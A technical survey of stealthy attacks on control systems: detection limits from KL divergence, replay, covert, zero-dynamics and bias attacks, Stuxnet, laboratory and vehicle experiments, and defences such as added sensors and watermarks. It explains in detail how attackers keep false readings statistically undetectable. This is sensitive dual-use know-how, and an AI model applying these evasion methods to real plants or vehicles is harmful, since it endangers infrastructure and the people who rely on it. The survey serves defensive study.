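A CUSUM or randomness test may still catch an attack that passes a chi-squared detector, and the operator can always add another test. To evade every possible test, an attacker has to keep the attacked readings statistically close to normal ones. Control theorists have worked out how this closeness limits any test's ability to detect the attack, and how much harm the attacker can do while maintaining it.

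### The limit on every test

A detector can raise a false alarm when there is no attack, or it can miss an attack. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that always sounds the alarm never misses an attack. A detector that sounds the alarm at random 1 per cent of the time, regardless of the readings, misses 99 per cent of attacks, so its false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to 1. A useful detector must bring that sum below 1.

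*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) derives the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result on statistical tests. The probability curves of a reading with and without the attack can be drawn on the same axes. For each possible value, a test must either sound the alarm, which adds the height of the normal curve to the false alarms, or stay silent, which adds the height of the attacked curve to the misses. The best test makes whichever choice adds the lower height, so its two error probabilities sum to the area that lies under both curves. The same argument applies to a long record if each possible record counts as one value.

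Suppose the residual is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack shifts its mean to 1. The probability curves with and without the attack overlap in an area of 0.62, so no test on a single reading can have a detection rate more than 38 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The best test reaches this limit by sounding the alarm above 0.5, which catches 69 per cent of attacked readings but also flags 31 per cent of normal ones. A chi-squared alarm with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, which triggers when the residual's absolute value exceeds 2.58, catches only 5.8 per cent of attacked readings.

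### Evidence per reading

The overlap is hard to calculate for long records, so theorists usually work with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is based on the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable a reading is under attack than in normal operation. For a shift of 1, a reading of 2 is 4.5 times more probable under attack, while a reading of 0 is only 0.6 times as probable. The ratios of independent readings multiply, so their logarithms add. The divergence is the average logarithm when the attack is real:

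D(Q‖P) = ∫ q(r) ln [q(r) / p(r)] dr

Here q is the probability density of the reading r under attack, and p is its density in normal operation. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by m, the integral equals m²/(2σ²), measured in nats (from "natural logarithm").

A shift of 1 gives 0.5 nats per reading, so 20 independent readings give 10 nats, which is enough to expose the attack. A test that sums the 20 readings, with a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent, detects the shift 98 per cent of the time, or 97 per cent if the operator doesn't know its direction. The chi-squared alarm, applied to the same readings one at a time, sounds at least once in about 70 per cent of attacks, but also in 18 per cent of 20-reading stretches with no attack.

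A shift of 0.1 provides 0.005 nats of evidence per reading, so it takes 2,000 readings to reach 10 nats. It raises the chi-squared alarm rate from 1 to 1.04 per cent, which an operator would not notice. But a test that adds up all 2,000 readings detects this shift as reliably as a test on 20 readings detects a shift of 1. An attacker who makes the shift ten times smaller therefore gets a hundred times as many readings before the evidence reaches the same level. These figures assume that the operator knows when the attack began and that the shift is constant, so a real detector would usually need more data.

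The divergence also limits every possible test, including those not yet invented. Khazraei and colleagues use a general inequality under which no test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than √(1 − e^(−D)), where D is the divergence of the whole record. For one reading shifted by 1, this limit is 63 percentage points, while the true maximum is 38. Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, add that a test's false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities must sum to at least ½e^(−D). For the 20 shifted readings, where D is 10 nats, this minimum is about 0.00002, while the best test's error probabilities sum to 0.025. A small divergence therefore guarantees that an attack is hard to detect, but an attack with a large divergence may be hard to detect too.

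### Three definitions of stealth

An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess at any time. This requires the attacked and normal readings to have identical distributions, and therefore zero divergence. The attack on both the pump and the gauge of the water tank is strictly stealthy because it subtracts its own effect from every reading. The attack that only subtracts a shrinking amount from the gauge reading is undetectable in the noise-free sense. However, it is not strictly stealthy if the operator has any statistical knowledge of the starting level, because it makes some starting levels appear more often than they should.

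Most attacks leave some evidence, and researchers use "epsilon-stealthy" for two different limits on it. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) limits how fast the evidence grows. Its definition covers detectors that keep the probability of missing an attack below some fixed level. As readings accumulate, a good detector can do this with a lower and lower false-alarm probability. The attack is epsilon-stealthy if no such detector's false-alarm probability shrinks exponentially at a rate faster than ε per reading. By the Chernoff-Stein lemma, the best achievable rate is the long-run average divergence per reading, so the attacker must keep that average at or below ε. This condition is also sufficient if the attacked readings are ergodic, meaning that one long record reveals their typical statistics.

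In *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, Khazraei and Pajic (2023) limit the total divergence instead. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate ever exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. For this, it is sufficient that the divergence of the whole record never exceeds ln[1/(1 − ε²)].

A constant shift of 0.1 is epsilon-stealthy under the first definition, with ε equal to 0.005 nats per reading, however long it lasts. The second definition, with ε set to 10 percentage points, limits the whole record to about 0.01 nats. The shift reaches that limit after two readings, and after seven the best test exceeds the 10-point margin.

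An attack can meet the second definition indefinitely if the evidence it leaves fades. The zero-dynamics attack on the two stores, started from rest, leaves a trace of 0.8ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ in an output with noise of variance 1. Over unlimited time, this trace provides only 0.39 nats of evidence, so the best possible test can detect the attack at most 34 percentage points more often than it raises a false alarm. If the attack starts ten times smaller, the evidence is a hundred times smaller and the margin falls to 3.5 points, but the hidden state still grows by 10 per cent a step.

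Khazraei and Pajic object that limiting the rate at which evidence accumulates still lets the total grow in proportion to time, so an epsilon-stealthy attack will eventually be detected. Their own definition is stronger because it requires the attack to remain stealthy at every moment after it begins.

The rate is still useful for plants where harm fades unless the attack continues. In the last section's example with a = 0.9, residual shifts that supply at most 0.01 nats in total can never push the estimation error past 0.16, and the error eventually dies away. A constant shift of 0.1 brings the error to 0.5 and holds it there. This attack is not stealthy under the second definition, but that definition does not show how long the harm can last. The rate does, since at 0.005 nats per reading an operator needs about 2,000 readings to collect 10 nats.

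### How much harm a given rate allows

Bai and colleagues calculated the most harm an attacker can do for each rate at which evidence of the attack accumulates. Their model is a linear plant with Gaussian noise and a Kalman filter that predicts its output. The plant has no invariant zeros, which rules out zero-dynamics attacks. The attacker can replace the controller's commands but not the sensor readings, and knows the model and the original commands but not the noise. Harm is measured as the filter's mean squared error in predicting the output before sensor noise is added, relative to the normal variance of the residual.

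For one output, an attack can multiply the variance of the residual by at most δ, where δ is the solution, no smaller than 1, of

δ = 1 + 2ε + ln δ.

The equation comes from setting ε equal to the evidence per reading from a Gaussian residual whose variance has grown by a factor δ, which is ½(δ − 1 − ln δ) nats. No other residual of the same average size supplies less evidence. Bai and colleagues show this by splitting the evidence into how well earlier residuals predict the next one and how far each residual's distribution departs from normal. The attack that does the most harm for a given amount of evidence therefore makes the residual look like ordinary noise with a larger variance.

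| Evidence per reading (nats) | Readings needed for 10 nats | Largest added error, relative to normal residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,000 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 2 | 12.6 |

As an attack becomes harder to detect, the error it adds shrinks relatively slowly. Reducing the evidence from 0.5 to 0.005 nats per reading gives the attacker a hundred times as long before detection but reduces the added error only about fourteenfold. When the evidence per reading is high, the added error grows in proportion to it.

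When the rate is zero, the added error is also zero, so a strictly stealthy attacker can do no harm in this model. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, which exclude plants with unstable zeros and attackers who can also alter sensor readings.

An attacker can reach the bound if the system is right-invertible, meaning that suitable commands can make the outputs follow any desired signal. This requires at least as many inputs as outputs. Knowing the plant's state then gives the attacker no advantage, because the only live information the attacker needs is the controller's own command. For other systems, the bound still holds, but an attacker may not be able to reach it. Bai and colleagues simulated a system with two inputs and three outputs, and their best attack came fairly close to the bound.

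### Nonlinear plants

An attacker who controls the sensors can do far more harm than this bound suggests. Khazraei and Pajic measure harm by how far the state departs from its attack-free path. They prove that this distance can grow without limit, however small the attacker must keep every detector's advantage, if two conditions hold. The first is that the plant is unstable without feedback, so that two copies that start almost together and receive the same inputs end up far apart. The second is that, with the controller running, two copies that start apart and experience the same disturbances converge exponentially fast. The attacker must control all the sensors and know the model, the state and the commands.

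The false readings describe a fictitious plant that starts slightly away from the real one and obeys the same laws. The controller responds to these readings and stabilizes the fictitious plant, which soon follows the path that the real plant would have taken without an attack. The only evidence of the attack is the gap between those two paths. This gap shrinks exponentially, so the total evidence is finite, and the attacker can make it as small as desired by starting with a smaller displacement. The real plant receives commands that are wrong for its actual state and drifts away, though a smaller initial displacement takes longer to cause harm.

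Khazraei and colleagues point out that the attack is harder to detect when the controller returns the system to its operating point faster, because the gap closes sooner. For linear systems whose sensors are all compromised, the theorem extends Mo and Sinopoli's result from one type of detector to every detector.

The theorem requires noise in the plant or the sensors, because without noise even a tiny displacement would be visible in principle. It also requires the attacker to know the state accurately. Khazraei and Pajic extend it to an attacker who only has an estimate of the state, but their limit on the evidence then includes a term that grows with every reading. The guarantee therefore holds only for a limited time, which depends on the quality of the estimate. They criticize the rate-based definition for the same weakness.

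One simulation tested the theory on a pole balanced on a cart, with chi-squared and CUSUM detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent. An attack based on a linear approximation worked only near the upright position. By the time the pole had tilted 23 degrees, the CUSUM detector was raising alarms about ten times as often as normal. An attack based on the full nonlinear model avoided this problem. In a second simulation, an attack made a hovering drone drift 20 metres in 50 seconds. The simulations used only these two detectors, so the claim about all detectors depends on the proof.

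### Controllers that use cameras

Khazraei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to controllers that use a neural network to extract information from camera images. Earlier research on fooling such networks mostly looked for small image changes, patches or painted lines that cause a wrong output. These can disrupt control, but an anomaly detector can often notice them because the resulting sequence of positions makes no physical sense. A stealthy attacker would instead supply images of a consistent but false situation. For a lane-keeping car, these would show the road from a slightly different position, with the difference growing over time.

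Certain conditions are sufficient for an attack to push the plant out of its safe region while evading every detector. The guarantee holds with the probability that an unattacked system would stay close to its operating point for as long as the attack needs. If the attacker can estimate the state accurately, the attack can come arbitrarily close to strict stealth. Otherwise, its stealth depends on how well the controller normally performs and how much harm the attacker wants to do.

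"Every detector" here means every detector that examines the positions the network extracts from the images, together with the other sensor readings, but not the images themselves. The attacker must also be able to produce exactly the image that the camera would have taken from the false position. An attacker whose images contained visible flaws might pass every test on the extracted positions and still fail a test on the pixels.

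### Likelihood tests and short records

The most direct way to use all the available evidence is to add up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, build such a detector for continuous-time systems and measure an attack's detectability by the average of this sum.

The chi-squared detector misses slow drifts that a likelihood test can detect. In the earlier example, twenty readings shifted by 1 raise the average sum of the squared residuals from 20 to 40. The sum's normal standard deviation is 6.3, so a chi-squared test has a good chance of detecting the shift. Two thousand readings shifted by 0.1 raise the average sum from 2,000 to 2,020, but its standard deviation is 63, so the same test is unlikely to detect the shift. Both records contain 10 nats of evidence, and a likelihood test is equally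 good at detecting either shift. As sampling becomes faster, the chi-squared test measures only the strength of the noise, which a drift does not change.

The best attack in continuous time differs from the one Bai and colleagues found. Patil and colleagues show that a detector can determine the strength of the noise exactly from a continuous record, so it would certainly detect an attacker who made the noise stronger. The best attack adds a bias instead, and the divergence is then half the expected integral over time of the squared bias relative to the noise.

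A likelihood test compares normal operation with a specific attack, but the operator doesn't know the real one. Zhou and Hu suggest first estimating the attack from the data and then testing whether that estimate explains the data much better than normal operation does. The divergence describes the best test against a known attack, so it is a cautious measure for an attacker to use, but it makes detection look easier than it is for the operator.

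The divergence can also be a poor guide when records are short, because the Chernoff-Stein lemma applies as the number of readings grows without limit. For 20 readings shifted by 1, the exponential e^(−10) suggests a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 22,000. The best test that misses no more than 1 per cent of attacks actually has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 63. The main correction to the exponent grows with the square root of the number of readings, and at 20 readings it is as large as the exponent itself. Patil and colleagues warn that the divergence may not be an appropriate measure of stealth for short records. They consider finding a better measure critical for applications that need the fastest possible detection, but leave it to future work.

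Because the divergence is an average, a rare event can also dominate it. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of shifting a reading by 100 standard deviations and otherwise does nothing. The divergence of that reading is about 50 nats, five times the amount that made the constant shift detectable. But the reading is unaltered 99 times out of 100, so the detection rate of any test on it can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 1 percentage point.

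### Illusory attacks on learned agents

The same measure applies to reinforcement learning agents, which learn to act by trial and error. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who alters what such an agent observes. They call an attack illusory if the agent's whole sequence of observations and actions stays statistically close to normal, and perfectly illusory if the distribution of that sequence is unchanged.

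In their simplest example, the environment starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, its average reward is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the reward to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time, which reveals the attack. A perfectly illusory attacker always lies about state 1 but lies about state 2 only half the time. The agent still sees state 1 a third of the time, so no test on its observations can detect the attack, and its average reward falls to 1/6. Strict stealth therefore reduces the possible harm only a little here, whereas in Bai and colleagues' model it prevents all harm. This attacker controls everything the agent observes and can hide the lies in the natural randomness of the starting state.

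Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from normal to attacked observations. The divergence isn't symmetric. If an attack doubles the variance of a Gaussian residual, the divergence is 0.15 nats in Bai and colleagues' direction and 0.10 in the other. Bai and colleagues' direction determines how fast the false-alarm rate can fall when the operator fixes the miss rate. The other determines how fast the miss rate can fall when the operator fixes the false-alarm rate.

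They also trained attacks on four simulated control tasks, including a balanced pole and a running robot. The agents had a learned anomaly detector that fed a CUSUM with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. It caught earlier types of attack nearly every time but rarely flagged the illusory ones. But for the attacks that were only approximately illusory, the researchers had adjusted the permitted divergence to this detector's sensitivity, and they could only estimate the divergence. Those results show that the attacks can evade one good detector, but they don't establish that the attacks would evade every test.

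Ten people unfamiliar with such attacks watched videos of the two simplest tasks and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They usually recognized the earlier attacks as suspicious, but there was no statistically significant difference between how often they flagged the illusory attacks and normal behaviour. With so few participants and such short videos, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

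## What attackers need, and what experiments have shown

Most of the results so far assume an attacker who knows the plant exactly and can change any signal the attack requires, but real attackers have limits. Teixeira and colleagues compare attacks by the three kinds of resources they use. System knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the plant, the controller and the detector. Disclosure resources let the attacker read commands and sensor readings. Disruption resources let the attacker change or block those signals, or interfere with the plant physically. They use these three as the axes of an "attack space", in which each type of attack has a position.

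Eavesdropping uses only disclosure resources and does no harm by itself, but it can supply data for another attack. Blocking sensor data uses only disruption resources. The operator will notice the missing data but may blame a poor network. Attacks that send false data need more, as the table shows.

| Attack | Knowledge | Signals to read | Signals to alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None for the false readings | Sensor readings, before the attack | The same readings, plus commands or the plant itself |
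| Covert | A model of the plant | None, in the simplest case | Commands and the readings they affect |
| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of the plant | None | Commands |
| Bias | The long-run effect of a constant false signal | None | Some commands or readings |

### How each attack keeps the residual small

In a replay attack, the intruder records readings during normal operation and later sends them in place of the real ones while a separate attack harms the plant. If the water tank has been at its target level all week, yesterday's readings fit the model's predictions as well as today's would. The attack stays hidden only if the recording comes from a period when the plant was steady and the operator has not changed the target since. If the target has gone up by 10 cm, the observer receives the new pump commands and predicts a rise that the old readings don't show.

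To stay hidden without a model of the plant, an attacker must replace every reading that would reveal the harm. Teixeira and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors must choose harm that does not affect the others, which requires some knowledge of how the plant's parts are connected. With respect to the untouched sensors, this is a zero-dynamics attack.

A covert attack alters commands and readings together, like the attack on the tank's pump and gauge. If the intruder adds 1 unit to every pump command, the level eventually rises by 5 cm. The intruder uses a copy of the tank model to calculate how much to subtract from each gauge reading. An intruder who thinks the tank loses a tenth of its excess each minute, when it actually loses a fifth, expects a rise of 10 cm and subtracts too much. With the Kalman filter from the first section, the average residual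 settles at about −1.7 cm, and the chi-squared alarm rate rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Teixeira and colleagues assume that a covert attacker has full knowledge of the plant, the controller and the detector. The attack in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* requires only a plant model, which can be approximate, and needs read access only if the attacker wants to steer the car along a chosen path. In the paper's simulations, the attacker used a simple linear model against a much more detailed simulated car. The false readings cancelled almost all of the attack's effect but left a small visible difference. One sensor measured forward acceleration, which depends on the product of two state variables. To cancel the effect on that sensor, the attacker also had to estimate the car's state, which requires reading the car's signals.

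Ding, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Application of the unified control and detection framework*, trace replay, covert and zero-dynamics attacks to a common cause. Once any initial error has faded, an observer's residual is a filtered version of the readings minus a filtered version of the commands:

r = M y − N u

If an attacker adds a_u to the commands and a_y to the readings, the residual changes by M a_y + N a_u, where M and N are filters determined by the model and the observer gain. The attack is invisible whenever this sum is zero. In a covert attack the two terms cancel, and in a zero-dynamics attack both are zero. A replay attack makes the sum approximately zero because, in a steady plant, old readings nearly match those the operator expects now. Ding and colleagues call these kernel attacks, after the kernel of a linear operation, which is the set of inputs it turns into zero.

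A bias attack changes the residual, but usually too little to set off the alarm. Suppose the intruder subtracts 3 cm from every gauge reading. The average residual jumps to −3 cm, then shrinks to −1.8 and −1.3, and settles at −1 as the observer adapts to the false readings. The chi-squared alarm has about a 32 per cent chance of sounding on the first sample, but only about 3 per cent once the residual has settled. The intruder can avoid the initial jump by introducing the bias gradually. If the controller sets the pump command to −0.3 times the reading, the water ends up 1.8 cm too high.

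To plan such an attack, the intruder needs to know how far a constant false signal eventually moves the state and the residual. Teixeira and colleagues use these two relationships to calculate the most harmful bias that stays under the threshold. The harm is limited unless some constant combination of false signals moves the state and leaves the residual at zero. Adding 1 unit to the tank's pump command and subtracting 5 cm from its gauge reading is one such combination. Within the linear model, there is therefore no limit to the harm an intruder who controls both signals can do, and the intruder needs to know only that each extra unit of pumping eventually raises the level by 5 cm.

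### Replayed readings outside the laboratory

The documented case of replay in a real attack is Stuxnet, malware aimed at the centrifuges of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes two attack routines in Stuxnet's code. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them back in a loop during the attack, so that the operators' screens and any alarm software would receive normal values. The security company Symantec also found code in an early version of Stuxnet that recorded normal values and replayed them. That code started recording only after the process reached a steady state, as the theory of replay attacks requires.

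According to Langner, Stuxnet's later routine, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, did not replay anything. It suspended the normal control program, so a display that read speeds from the controller's memory would have kept showing the last values stored there. Most accounts of Stuxnet concentrate on this routine and wrongly attribute the replay to it.

The attackers could replay the readings without a model of the plant, but Langner concludes that they needed deep physical knowledge of it to manipulate the underlying process. The false values came from inside the industrial controllers, so any program that relied on those controllers for data would have received them.

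The extent of the damage is uncertain. Langner notes that no information is available on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Symantec says it is unclear whether the earlier attack succeeded. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that attackers have built replay into a weapon, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

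Teixeira and colleagues cite an experiment in which water was pumped out of an irrigation system while false water-level readings hid the loss.

There seems to be no public record of a zero-dynamics attack outside a laboratory. Wolleswinkel and colleagues list Stuxnet, a breach of the Maroochy water system and attacks on the Ukrainian power grid as real attacks on industrial control systems. For zero-dynamics attacks, they cite theoretical work and one experiment, by Teixeira and colleagues. The lack of cases is some reason to think such attacks are rare, but a successful one might look like an equipment failure and never be recorded as an attack.

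### An experiment with four tanks

The experiment used two upper tanks that drain into two lower ones. Each of two pumps feeds one lower tank and the upper tank on the opposite side, so some of its water reaches the other lower tank after a delay. Sensors measure the levels in the lower tanks, and valves set how each pump's flow divides. The plant has an unstable zero if most of the water goes to the upper tanks, but not if most goes to the lower ones.

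A remote computer ran the controller and a detector based on a Kalman filter, and communicated with the plant over a wireless network that included a relay device. The detector raised an alarm when the size of the residual reached 0.4. Of this threshold, 0.15 allowed for normal deviations, and Teixeira and colleagues chose the other 0.25 "for illustration purposes". They treated an empty or overflowing tank as unsafe and staged four attacks.

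| Attack | What the attacker did | Effect on the plant | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked data | Stopped 90 per cent of sensor messages | No significant change | None |
| Replay | Replayed one sensor's readings and opened a tap on an upper tank | Upper tank emptied | None |
| Zero-dynamics | Altered both pump commands | Upper tank emptied | Only after the tank was empty |
| Bias | Slowly altered one pump command and one reading | Upper tank overflowed | None |

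In the replay run, the attacker began sending old readings about 10 seconds before opening the tap. The tap stayed open for about 80 seconds, and the replay continued for another 100 seconds until the plant had returned to normal. If the replay had stopped when the tap closed, the real readings would have revealed the missing water.

The zero-dynamics attack began about 30 seconds into the run, with the valves set so that the plant had an unstable zero. The residual rose slightly but was still below the threshold at about 55 seconds, when one of the upper tanks was empty. Shortly afterwards a pump reached its limit and the linear model no longer described the plant. The residual then rose steeply and set off the alarm, but the plant had already entered an unsafe state.

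The pump's saturation therefore exposed the attack but did not prevent the harm. Teixeira and colleagues warn that oversized actuators make such attacks more dangerous, because the attack can run longer before reaching a limit. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* explains that saturation can expose a zero-dynamics attack and cap its harm, but makes little difference to the stealth of a replay attack. A covert attacker can stay within the actuator limits if they are known; otherwise, saturation may stop the altered readings from cancelling out the effect of the altered commands.

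The bias attack began at about 70 seconds and made a tank overflow at about 225 seconds. The attacker then withdrew the bias, and the plant was back at its normal level by about 350 seconds. The residual stayed within its permitted range throughout. The valves were set for this run so that the plant had no unstable zero, which shows that a plant without unstable zeros can still be open to a bias attack.

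An experiment on one laboratory plant can show that an attack is physically possible. Even with real pumps, nonlinear flow, noise and a wireless link, the zero-dynamics attack was not detected before a tank ran dry. A simulation based on the attacker's own equations could not have shown this. The paper presents only one run of each attack, so it gives no success rate. The researchers who carried out the attacks had also modelled the plant, so they had knowledge that an outsider would have to obtain.

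The results also depend on the detector. Teixeira and colleagues did not tune the threshold to a particular false-alarm rate, so a stricter setting might have caught more. They also tested only a threshold on the current residual. A CUSUM, which accumulates evidence over time, might have detected the bias attack because it lasted for minutes. The zero-dynamics attack left much less time for evidence to accumulate.

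### The cost of a wrong model

One objection to zero-dynamics attacks is that they require an exact model of the plant, which not even the operator of an industrial plant has. Park and colleagues agree that this requirement is unrealistic. They show that if the attacker's growth rate differs at all from the plant's true zero, the output eventually grows at the attacker's rate.

The two stores illustrate this. Suppose the attacker believes that x1 is multiplied by 0.5 at each sample, but the true figure is 0.6. The plant's zero is then 1.0 instead of 1.1, so the plant no longer hides a motion that grows by 10 per cent a step. If the attacker applies the old input, 0.3 × 1.1ᵏ, then x1 follows 0.6 × 1.1ᵏ instead of 0.5 × 1.1ᵏ, while x2 still follows 1.1ᵏ. This leaves out the start-up trace, which fades. The output is

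2 × 0.6 × 1.1ᵏ − 1.1ᵏ = 0.2 × 1.1ᵏ.

By step 27 the output averages 2.6, just past the alarm threshold of 2.58, so the alarm has about an even chance of sounding at each sample. If x2 has a safe limit of 50, the operator has plenty of warning, because the attack does not exceed that limit until step 42, when the output is about 11 standard deviations from zero.

Starting smaller and waiting longer helps an attacker with an exact model, but it no longer works here. The output is always a fifth of x2, so an attack that starts at a tenth of the size still produces the same output by the time it does the same harm.

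How much warning the operator gets depends on the size of the error. The table assumes that the attacker always believes the figure is 0.5.

| True figure for x1 | Output when x2 reaches 50 | Value of x2 when the output reaches the alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | Never |
| 0.51 | 0.8 | 152 |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 13 |

An error of 0.01 in the attacker's model is enough to make the output grow without limit, as Park and colleagues' result implies. But x2 exceeds its safe limit of 50 while the average output is still less than one standard deviation from zero. The model therefore only has to be accurate enough for the harm to come before the alarm. The operator's safety margins matter as much as the attacker's accuracy. If the safe limit were 10, even an attacker who was wrong by 0.1 could push x2 past it before the output reached the alarm threshold.

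An attacker may also succeed with a model of only part of the plant. Teixeira and colleagues describe a local zero-dynamics attack, in which the hidden motion stays inside one subsystem. The attacker needs to know that subsystem and how it affects the rest of the plant, but the motion must not affect the sensor readings or anything the subsystem passes to its neighbours. Fewer plants allow a motion that meets both conditions.

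### Models learned from data

Attackers who lack design documents might try to learn a model by watching the plant. In *On Zero-Dynamics Stealthy Attacks with Learned State Space Models*, Harshbarger, Natarajan and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who uses grey-box identification, which combines partial knowledge of a system with estimates from its data. The attacker could learn a model accurate enough to succeed with high probability, but small improvements to the anomaly detector drastically reduced that probability.

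The example of the two stores suggests why. When the attacker's model is slightly wrong, the leak into the output grows in proportion to the harm, so a detector that can notice a leak half as large stops the attack at half the harm. If the model was only just good enough, the attack can go from likely to succeed to likely to fail. A more sensitive detector would limit an attacker with an exact model much less, because the only leak is the start-up trace.

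Harshbarger and colleagues also studied sampling the plant less often, which gives the attacker less data to learn from but makes the plant harder to control. Their study supports the objection that model error protects real plants, provided the operator has a good detector. Before the detector was improved, the attacker's learned models were often adequate, so the study does not support relying on the attacker's ignorance alone.

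### Replacing knowledge with access

Some attacks use the plant's live signals to avoid needing an exact model. In what Park and colleagues call a robust zero-dynamics attack, the attacker reads the commands and outputs and keeps correcting the false input for the difference between the assumed plant and the real one, rather than calculating the whole input in advance. The attacker still needs a rough model and some idea of how wrong it could be. In the attack space, the robust attack requires less system knowledge than the conventional one but more disclosure resources. An intruder who can alter pump commands but cannot read the sensors could attempt only the conventional attack.

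The robust attack also has a more modest goal, which is to keep the output within a small tolerance only until the hidden state has passed a chosen level. During that time the plant's output resembles that of the attacker's assumed model. An attack during a change of target could therefore be detected if the real plant responds to the change differently from the model. For this reason, Park and colleagues expect the attack to work best when the plant is steady or the model error is small.

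Their evidence is a mathematical proof and simulations of a hydro-turbine power system, not an experiment on a physical plant. Such attacks may still be detectable. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) proposes a detector for them in nonlinear systems with several inputs and outputs.

Wolleswinkel and colleagues' relaxed attack accepts a small deviation in the output. In simulations of a floating wind turbine, actuator limits exposed the conventional attack before it did any harm, but the relaxed attack succeeded. It also succeeded when the attacker knew only a range for the turbine's starting state. The attacker still had the correct plant model, so the simulations did not test whether the attack tolerates model error.

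Two vehicle studies from 2026 include attacks that need no model of the car. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* tests a replay attack on a simulated car. The car was following a repeating steering pattern, so ten seconds of old readings looked normal while false steering commands changed its actual motion. A zero-dynamics attack on the same car died out because the car had only stable zeros. For this car, an attacker with old recordings was more dangerous than one who had an exact model but could alter only the commands.

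The other study, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026), simulated a slow bias attack on a lane-keeping system. The attacker had no equations for the car and no information about its state estimator or detectors. The attacker learned how one sensor's readings usually behave only from recordings of normal network traffic, and kept the false readings close to that pattern. The controller responded by steering the car out of its lane, and the car stayed out for most of the attack.

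During the attack, five machine-learning detectors raised alarms only slightly more often than in normal driving, and a chi-squared detector raised them less often. The same detectors usually caught cruder attacks, except for blocked messages, which a separate monitor caught every time. An attacker with the full model and the detector's statistics did no better than the one with only recordings, so keeping the car's design secret would have given no protection, at least in this simulation.

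The attacker still had to record long stretches of normal traffic, get between the sensor and the control unit, and overwrite readings as they passed. Driving conditions during the attack also had to resemble those in the recordings. The results are averages over three simulated runs on a linear model of a small vehicle at low speed, which is much weaker evidence than a test on a real car. None of the detectors was a CUSUM, which is designed to catch the kind of small, persistent deviation the attack relied on.

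The study also compares the attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. The standard assigns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires, and a lower total means a more feasible attack. The attack with the full model scored 21 (low feasibility), and the attack without one scored 8 (high feasibility). Inside knowledge accounts for seven of the 13 points between them, and time and expertise account for the rest. A manufacturer that considered only attackers with the full model would therefore have greatly underestimated how feasible an attack was.

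## Ways to expose or limit hidden attacks

Every hidden attack depends on a condition that the operator may be able to remove. Zero-dynamics attacks rely on gaps in what the sensors measure, and replay attacks rely on steady readings. Covert attacks require control of every relevant sensor, and bias attacks require a loose detection threshold. Extra sensors, test signals, changes to the plant and better detectors remove different conditions, so a defence that stops one attack may not stop another.

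### Sensors the attacker cannot falsify

Suppose the operator of the two stores adds a sensor that measures x1. A motion would then stay hidden only if it kept both x1 and 2x1 − x2 at zero, which forces x2 to zero, so no invariant zero remains. If the attacker applies the usual input, 0.3 × 1.1ᵏ, with the system initially at rest, and the new sensor's noise has variance 1, that sensor's average residual first exceeds the alarm threshold of 2.58 at step 18. By then x2 is about 5.5, well below its safe limit of 50.

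The operator also has to choose which sensor to protect. Protecting only the new sensor leaves one motion the attacker can hide, a deviation in x2 that shrinks by a fifth at each step. If the operator protects only the original sensor instead, the attacker can hide the growing motion again just by falsifying the new sensor to keep the reported x1 at its expected value.

*Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* gives the same result for cars, adapted from earlier work. A lateral acceleration sensor picks up the sideways slide that a yaw-rate sensor misses, because the tyres resist the slide, so a car with both measurements has no invariant zeros. Measuring both also protects against the effects of tyre wear. If a car measures only lateral acceleration, its hidden motion dies out when the car is new but can grow if the rear tyres lose enough grip relative to the front ones. For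 the simulated hatchback in the study, the rear tyres' cornering stiffness would have to fall by nearly a quarter for this to happen.

This protection applies to attacks on the commands. *Dual Rate Control for Security in Cyber-physical Systems* notes that it does not stop a covert attack that controls every reading, so at least one sensor has to be secure. An intruder may also be able to corrupt two measurements by controlling one device. For example, a single inertial unit can supply both a car's yaw rate and its acceleration. Extra sensors cost money, and some quantities are hard to measure.

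### Test signals and what they miss

A watermark is a small, secret random signal that the operator adds to the commands. The plant responds to it, so genuine readings contain a trace of the latest watermark, while replayed readings contain one from an old watermark.

In the water tank, the controller sets the pump command to −0.3 times the reading plus a random number with mean zero, called a watermark. The Kalman filter receives the full command, so the watermark does not affect the residual in normal operation. During a replay, the filter predicts the response to the new random numbers while the readings show the response to the old ones, so the residual's variance rises. The watermark also disturbs the water level.

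| Variance of the watermark | Variance of the water level | Chi-squared alarm rate during replay |
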